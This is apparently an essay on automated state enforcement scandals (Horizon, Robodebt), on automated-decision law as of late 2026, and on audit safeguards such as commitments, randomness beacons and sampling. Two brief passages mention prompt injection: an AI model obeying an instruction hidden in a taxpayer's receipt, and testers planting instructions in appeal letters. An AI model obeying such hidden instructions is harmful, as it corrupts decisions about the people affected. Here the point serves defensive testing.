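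In 2019 a group of subpostmasters won a civil case establishing that Horizon was unreliable. Courts began to overturn convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by legislation in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption. It warned that having to prove every device works could slow prosecutions, since many now depend on text messages and other digital records. It also blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new rule could not prevent if a prosecutor was willing to mislead the court. But under the old rule the Post Office would at least have had to make a case that Horizon worked, and the defence could have tested that case. The presumption was still in force when Solicitors Journal called for reform later in 2025.

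A police investigation was still under way in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's chief lawyer from 2015 to 2019, faces disciplinary proceedings for allegedly failing to cooperate with the public inquiry by refusing to testify in 2024, long after the convictions. While she ran the legal department, the Post Office fought the subpostmasters' civil case at a cost of more than £100 million in public money.

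### What a human reviewer adds

After each scandal, critics asked for a person to check the machine's decisions. How much this helps depends on how often that person rejects the wrong ones.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

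Suppose a machine wrongly flags 100 people. If reviewers followed wrong advice as often as those students did, they would clear 35 of them. The other 65 would be penalized, and might find the penalty harder to contest because a person had approved it.

Officials may not defer to automated advice as students did in flight-simulator experiments. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. The experiments found no evidence that people follow a prediction more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, regardless of its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern,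 but they took part shortly after the childcare scandal, which may have made them more careful.

These results don't contradict the flight experiment, because people may defer to algorithms no more than to experts and still defer too much to both. A reviewer inclined to believe a stereotype is also a poor safeguard against a model that has learned the same one.

Whether officials defer to the computer also depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Senegal's tax inspectors left many of the cases the computer selected undone, and they had their own reasons to prefer other firms. A benefits officer gains nothing by rejecting a fraud flag and may have to explain herself if the claimant turns out to have cheated, but she can blame the computer if she accepts a flag that is wrong. Dutch food inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from their software's assessment, so agreeing with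 it was less work.

Even a sceptical reviewer needs information the machine didn't have. Someone who checked the Robodebt calculation for the woman in the example would have found the arithmetic correct, since 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000. To find the mistake, they would have had to get her payslips, as compliance officers did before 2015. If that took three hours a case, 20,000 cases a week would need about 1,600 full-time staff. The government expected Robodebt to save money largely because it would not employ these staff.

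### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The last exception allows a legislature to permit fully automated fines or benefit cuts if the law includes suitable safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors, with at least a right to human intervention.

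In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official approve every score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the company that can explain it would not count as having decided anything.

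The Dutch parents were in much the same gap, because the model only produced scores and staff couldn't see the reasons for them. The ruling could cover a public risk score that leads officials to stop payments almost automatically. It probably doesn't cover a score used only to select tax returns for inspection, since an inspection may not affect a person significantly enough.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and several police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence. Suppliers must test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights, keep logs, tell people that the system is in use and assign trained staff with the power to override it. The Act requires that those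 staff be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the authority to explain the system's role in it.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act set them to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start to 2 December 2027. As originally passed, the Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Some bans have applied since February 2025, including one on predicting from a profile alone that a person will commit a crime.

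The Act also has large gaps in its coverage of automated enforcement. Its preamble says that AI used in tax and customs authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk police AI. Ordinary speed cameras and plate readers probably fall outside the high-risk list too. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt needed nothing more advanced than division, so a European equivalent would probably fall outside the Act. The GDPR would still apply because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

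#### Britain

Britain inherited the GDPR's rule on automated decisions and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been able to make significant decisions by machine alone without needing one of the EU's three exceptions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so having an official approve every case without reading it should not be enough to avoid these safeguards.

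The burden falls on the person affected, who has to receive the notice, understand it and object. Only about 40% of people responded in the Robodebt pilots. The rest would also have had a right to contest, but only those who knew about the debt could have used it.

#### Australia

Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, more than three years after the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider one. The commission wanted people to have a clear route to review, agencies to explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts to have access to the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. The government counted 56 recommendations, though the commission listed 57, and accepted all 56 at least in principle.

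Progress since then has been slow. A public consultation ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, but by early November it had not said when a draft would appear. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September. The bill would require agencies to tell people when a machine has made a decision, explain the reasons and guarantee a review. The House of Representatives was still considering it in November, according to a Vietnamese press report, Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

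People often can't tell whether a machine decided their case. Australia's information regulator found that only four of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

Since November 2025, the government has also used software to set the level of home-care funding for older people. Human assessors collect the information it uses but can't override the result. iTnews reports that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse received a lower level of support. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to give assessors the final say, but as of July the lower house had not.

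## Which safeguards make automated enforcement harder to corrupt?

The people accused in the Robodebt and Horizon scandals had to show that a system was wrong without seeing its records. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes how an agency could instead prove that it followed its own rule, even if it has to keep the rule secret. This would make it harder for officials to choose a target first and invent the rule afterwards, or to make an exception for a friend.

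### Proving that an agency followed a secret rule

The agency starts by making a cryptographic commitment, which lets it commit to a rule without revealing it. It runs the file containing the rule through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. It then publishes the string and keeps the file private. Changing even one character of the file would produce a different string, and nobody has a practical way to find another file that produces the same one. If a court later orders the agency to hand over the rule, the court can hash the file and compare the result with the published string.

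Short secrets need extra protection. If a file contained only a risk score from 1 to 10, an outsider could hash all ten possibilities and see which one matched. The agency therefore adds a long random number, called a salt, to the file before hashing it.

The agency has to commit to its rules early, because a corrupt tax authority could otherwise guess what an opponent's tax return will look like and write a rule to catch it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a rule that adds weight for a particular postal code, gender and birth month, which may be enough to single out one person. They recommend publishing the commitment long before the agency makes any decisions.

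A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed result, without revealing any of the three. A trader could use such a proof to show that she had paid enough tax on her sales without disclosing her prices.

Random selection needs its own safeguard because a rigged result could also have come up by chance. An official can rerun a computer draw thousands of times in a few minutes and keep the result he prefers. An employee of the US Multi-State Lottery Association went to prison for installing software on the computer that ran its draws and using what he learned from it to buy winning tickets. An agency can avoid suspicion of rigging by announcing in advance which future number it will use from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues new random numbers on a schedule.

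### A small audit lottery

*Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, from the US standards agency NIST, outlines a draw of this kind for choosing which officials to audit. Suppose a tax office uses the same method to pick one of five firms and wants riskier firms to have a higher chance of being picked.

| Firm | Secret risk score | Chance of an audit | Range of winning numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 0 to 0.10 |
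| B | 6 | 30% | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| C | 4 | 20% | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| D | 5 | 25% | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| E | 3 | 15% | 0.85 to 1 |

1. On Monday the office scores the firms with its secret formula. It divides each score by the total, 20, to get the firm's chance, and gives each firm a range of that width.
2. It publishes the firms' names, with commitments to the formula, each firm's data, its score and its range. It also announces that it will use the beacon's number from noon on Wednesday.
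3. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs that the formula produced the scores, that the chances add up to 100%, that the ranges leave no gaps and that no firm appears twice.
4. At noon on Wednesday the beacon issues its number. Anyone can hash this together with the office's announcement and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, say 0.47.
5. The office audits firm C and proves that 0.47 lies in C's range.

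Outsiders can check the draw without learning the scores. An official who wanted to catch firm B could no longer choose it directly, but he could still put false information in its file before Monday, because the proofs cover only the calculation, not whether the data is true.

The office must also decide in advance what to do if, for example, firm C has closed. Otherwise staff could choose the replacement themselves.

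A dishonest office could prepare several versions of the list, commit to all of them and reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) calculates how much this helps someone with ten bad items among 1,000 when auditors inspect a random 10%. All ten escape inspection 35% of the time with one draw, and 88% of the time with five secret draws to choose from.

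Their solution is to register each commitment with several independent servers under a name agreed in advance. An honest server accepts only one commitment per name, so a second version can't collect all the required receipts if even one server is honest. The auditor also asks the servers what they registered, which stops the office from abandoning an unwelcome draw and blaming a technical fault. However, a real fault at one server can make an honest office fail the audit.

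Chile's Comptroller General has piloted a random-number beacon for choosing which officials to audit. The office has to make these selections at random and had been exposed to accusations of political persecution, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The University of Chile beacon issues a number every minute and draws on sources such as earthquake measurements and live radio. *Achieving transparency in public decision making processes via verifiable Randomness*, a thesis on the project, describes a working prototype that produces a package of evidence with each selection and a program for checking it. The pilot shows that a public agency can run such a draw, but it does not show that the draw reduces corruption.

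Beacons can also fail. In June 2025 NIST announced a free public beacon based on quantum physics, which had produced a number in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts over its first 40 days. An agency using it would need a published rule for the 0.3% of attempts that fail.

Commitments take very little computation. In tests by Karamuk and colleagues, committing to 100,000 items took a fifth of a second. Zero-knowledge proofs can take much more, especially for AI models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the time and memory they need depend heavily on the model's design and the length of the text. It proposes running the model on secure hardware that certifies which model was used. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) considers full zero-knowledge auditing most suitable for audits on demand. An agency could therefore commit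 to every decision and produce zero-knowledge proofs only for decisions that somebody challenges.

Proof that a rule was applied correctly doesn't show that the rule is lawful or sensible. Robodebt divided annual incomes in the same way for everyone, so the department could have proved that it applied the rule correctly, even though the rule was unlawful. If an AI model followed an instruction hidden in a taxpayer's receipt, the proof would still be valid, because the model did produce that result from that receipt.

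### Cases that never enter the draw

Suppose a sixth firm, F, belongs to the tax director's cousin, and somebody leaves it off the list. The other five firms' chances still add up to 100%, and every proof is still valid. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving who was entered in a lottery is harder than proving that the draw was fair. They also warn about invented entries. In an audit lottery, invented firms would waste audits and make real firms less likely to be audited.

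In the five-firm example, a rival might notice that F's name is missing. But an agency usually can't publish the names of benefit claimants or suspected tax evaders, so an auditor needs another list to compare with the agency's.

Company auditors have the same problem. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies, points out that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. To look for missing sales, an auditor might start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

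An auditor can test an enforcement system in the same way. She picks a case at random from an independent register, looks for it in the system and repeats. Let w be the share of cases that insiders have withheld. The chance that one randomly chosen case is in the system is 1 − w. The chance that all n chosen cases are there is (1 − w)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing is

P = 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

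To make P at least some target p, the auditor needs (1 − w)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − w) ≤ log(1 − p). Since log(1 − w) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − w)

In Madagascar, insiders kept 7.2% of customs declarations out of the random assignment of inspectors. At that rate, an auditor would need to check 41 randomly chosen declarations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case, since log(0.05) / log(0.928) is 40.1. The US food safety inspectorate uses the same formula in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020).

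| Share of cases withheld | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 7.2% | 41 | 62 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the system, so 41 would be enough for ten thousand cases or ten million. But the number rises quickly as withholding gets rarer. Insiders who withheld only the most valuable 0.1% of cases could cost the state a lot and still probably escape a sample of 41. The auditor should therefore check large cases more often, or check them all. She should also sample from the whole year, because the Madagascan insiders withheld declarations only during short periods, which a sample from a single week could miss.

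A case may be missing because of an ordinary clerical delay rather than corruption, so somebody has to find out why. If such delays leave 1% of cases missing, checking 41 cases will turn up at least one missing case about a third of the time.

If both lists are electronic, the agency should compare them in full, as the company running the draw in Madagascar did every day. Sampling is more useful when records are on paper or each check takes time.

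The other list also has to be independent. A customs service's list of cleared goods won't include a container that left the port undeclared, but the shipping company's records might. There is no ready-made list of speeding cars, but an agency can create one by sending its own cars past speed cameras at known speeds and random times. If 7.2% of offences were going missing at random, 41 such trips would probably reveal it, as long as nobody handling the tickets could recognise the test cars.

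### Separating access and recording every change

An insider who can edit data, change settings and cancel penalties can rig a case alone. If the agency gives these powers to different people, a corrupt technician can still enter the wrong speed limit but can't cancel a friend's ticket, and a clerk who cancels tickets can't alter the photographs to justify a cancellation. Staff have to collude or share passwords to get around the separation.

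Separating duties costs money and slows urgent repairs. A town with three employees may not have enough people for it, though it could ask another public body to handle cancellations. Separation is also hard to audit from case files. According to the PCAOB, sampling generally doesn't work for controls that depend mainly on separating duties. An auditor can instead check who has which permissions and try to change a camera's settings from a clerk's account.

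A log of every change and cancelled penalty helps catch people who misuse their access. But Kroll and colleagues note that attackers often rewrite logs to hide what they did. A hash chain makes this harder because each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, so anyone who changes an old entry must also change every later entry, as IEEE Spectrum explains.

A clerk who controls the whole log can cancel a friend's ticket on Monday, delete the log entry on Friday, and recalculate the hash chain so that it looks intact. He can't hide the deletion if the agency sends the latest hash to a court every evening, because the recalculated chain won't match the hash the court received on Monday. In NIST's quantum beacon, several organisations similarly link their chains so that each can detect changes in the others' data.

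The same protection can extend to evidence. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute recommends that camera evidence be read-only and become invalid if anyone alters it. For secret investigations, *AUDIT* proposes that judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their surveillance actions and prove in zero knowledge that they are following the rules. It was designed for court-ordered surveillance, but a tax authority could log confidential fraud investigations in a similar way.

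Even a perfect log doesn't show a ticket that somebody held back before entering it. The agency can look for missing tickets by checking that every recorded offence is accounted for. If cameras recorded 10,000 offences, and the system contains 8,900 penalties, 700 logged cancellations and 380 pending cases, 20 offences are missing.

### Checking decisions against the facts

Records can be false even if they are complete and no one has altered them. To detect this, an agency needs someone independent to establish the facts of a random sample of cases and compare them with the records.

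The best experimental evidence for such checks comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were typically higher.

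The experiment covered 473 plants and placed 233 of them under a new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes. Researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy. Auditors reported more truthfully under the new system, and the plants reduced their pollution.

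The experiment tested these changes together, so it doesn't show how much the repeat readings would achieve alone. The combination makes sense, though, because auditors on a flat fee would still have a reason to please a plant that chose and paid them, and without repeat readings they would gain by doing as little work as possible.

Camera contracts have a similar weakness. Even if a city pays the company a flat fee, the city gains from extra fines, and the company may neglect maintenance. An arrangement closer to Gujarat's would put the fines in a state-wide fund, pay operators a fixed fee from it, and have a separate party test their cameras at random. Cities would lose revenue, so some might stop using cameras even where they save lives.

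Random checks should include the cases a system drops as well as those it penalises. Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras discarded about 206 million assessments in 2024. If one discarded image in 1,000 showed an offence, the system would have missed more than 200,000 offences. An auditor would need to check 2,995 randomly chosen discarded images for a 95% chance of finding at least one offence. At 30 seconds an image, that would take about 25 hours.

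This assumes she recognises every offence she sees. If she recognises only half, the formula still works if w is halved. For example, to detect false decisions that make up 7.2% of cases, she would need 82 checks instead of 41.

Better information may achieve less without independent checks. In a randomised trial in Madagascar's customs service, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) gave inspectors better information and monitored their performance. They concluded that the information helped to curb fraud but that corruption appeared to limit its effect. According to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, inspectors who received detailed comments on risky declarations reported more fraud, but tax revenue changed little, especially on declarations with a lot of tax at stake.

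### Hostile testing before launch

An agency can also pay people to attack a system before criminals do. The testers need to act as insiders as well as drivers or claimants. For example, the agency could give one tester a clerk's account and ask them to remove a ticket without leaving a trace. An agency that plans to use an AI model should let testers hide instructions for the model in appeal letters.

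Testers find more flaws when they can read the code, because they can see which inputs are likely to change the program's behaviour. They still can't try every input, and a deliberate flaw may be very hard to spot. Kroll and colleagues cite secret back doors that went unnoticed for years in commercial security products, despite extensive expert review.

A dishonest supplier could also program a camera to use the correct speed limit only in test mode, much as Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. Unannounced tests on cameras in use would help to catch this.

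The agency also has to keep using the software that was approved. Kroll and colleagues report that some US election authorities used uncertified updates instead of the certified voting software because they wanted new functions or fixes. If the testers publish a hash of the approved version, anyone who can inspect the installed copy can detect a change. The agency then has to pay for another test after every important update, or keep using software with known faults until the testers finish.

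### Using appeals as error data

A successful appeal may reveal a fault that affects many other people. Singapore's police follow up when this happens, but the department behind Robodebt did not.

To find such faults, an agency can count successful appeals by camera, rule and reviewer. Suppose it has 500 cameras that each issue 100 tickets a month, and 2% of tickets are normally cancelled on appeal. An average camera then has two cancellations a month. A camera will have eight or more by chance less than once in 1,000 months, so if the agency checks every camera that reaches eight, it should get about one false alarm every two months across all 500. If it finds a wrong setting, it can cancel all the affected tickets, including those of people who never appealed.

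A low number of appeals doesn't show that a system is accurate, because many people with good grounds never appeal. Appeals also reveal almost nothing about collusion. The agency should therefore re-examine a random sample of uncontested penalties and a sample of cancellations.

### Overrides that are hard to sell

Officials who can override an automated decision can also take bribes to do so. Australia's home-care system removed this risk by not letting assessors override the software, but this also stopped them from correcting its mistakes.

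A compromise is to let officials override the software but require them to give a reason, which is recorded in a log they can't change. Someone else then reviews a random sample of the overrides. The reason should refer to something the reviewer can check. For example, citing a driver's hospital admission record is better than writing "medical emergency". The system should also leave room for circumstances nobody anticipated.

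The number of reviews needed depends on what an override is worth. Suppose, as in the earlier bribery example, that an official has a job worth 2,000 to him and could cancel a fine of 100. If a reviewer recognises a corrupt override half the time, and the agency reviews a share q of overrides, the official's expected loss is

q × 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000q

This exceeds the fine when q is above 10%, so the driver can't offer a large enough bribe to be worth taking. For a haulage company with 1,000 in fines, even reviewing every override would only match the value of the bribe. A second official, chosen at random, should therefore have to approve large cancellations before they take effect.

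Officials shouldn't know in advance which of their overrides will be reviewed. The agency could close the override log each Friday, publish its hash, and use Saturday's number from a public randomness beacon to choose the sample. It also needs enough reviewers to read the files properly.

If the agency reviews only overrides, the safest choice for an official is always to agree with the computer. The agency should therefore also sample refused requests, and treat an unjustified refusal as seriously as an unjustified favour. Checking refusals also matters because an official could extort money for a correction the claimant was entitled to. According to the World Bank article, pressure to reduce corruption can make extortion worse, and customs inspectors may improve their fraud figures by targeting people without political connections.

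Someone also has to act on what the reviewers find. In Madagascar, the managers who reformed customs faced strikes, personal threats and intimidation from politically connected firms that had lost their privileges. The World Bank article concludes that such managers need political support and protection from retaliation. A junior reviewer who finds that a powerful company has bought an override would need at least as much support and protection.
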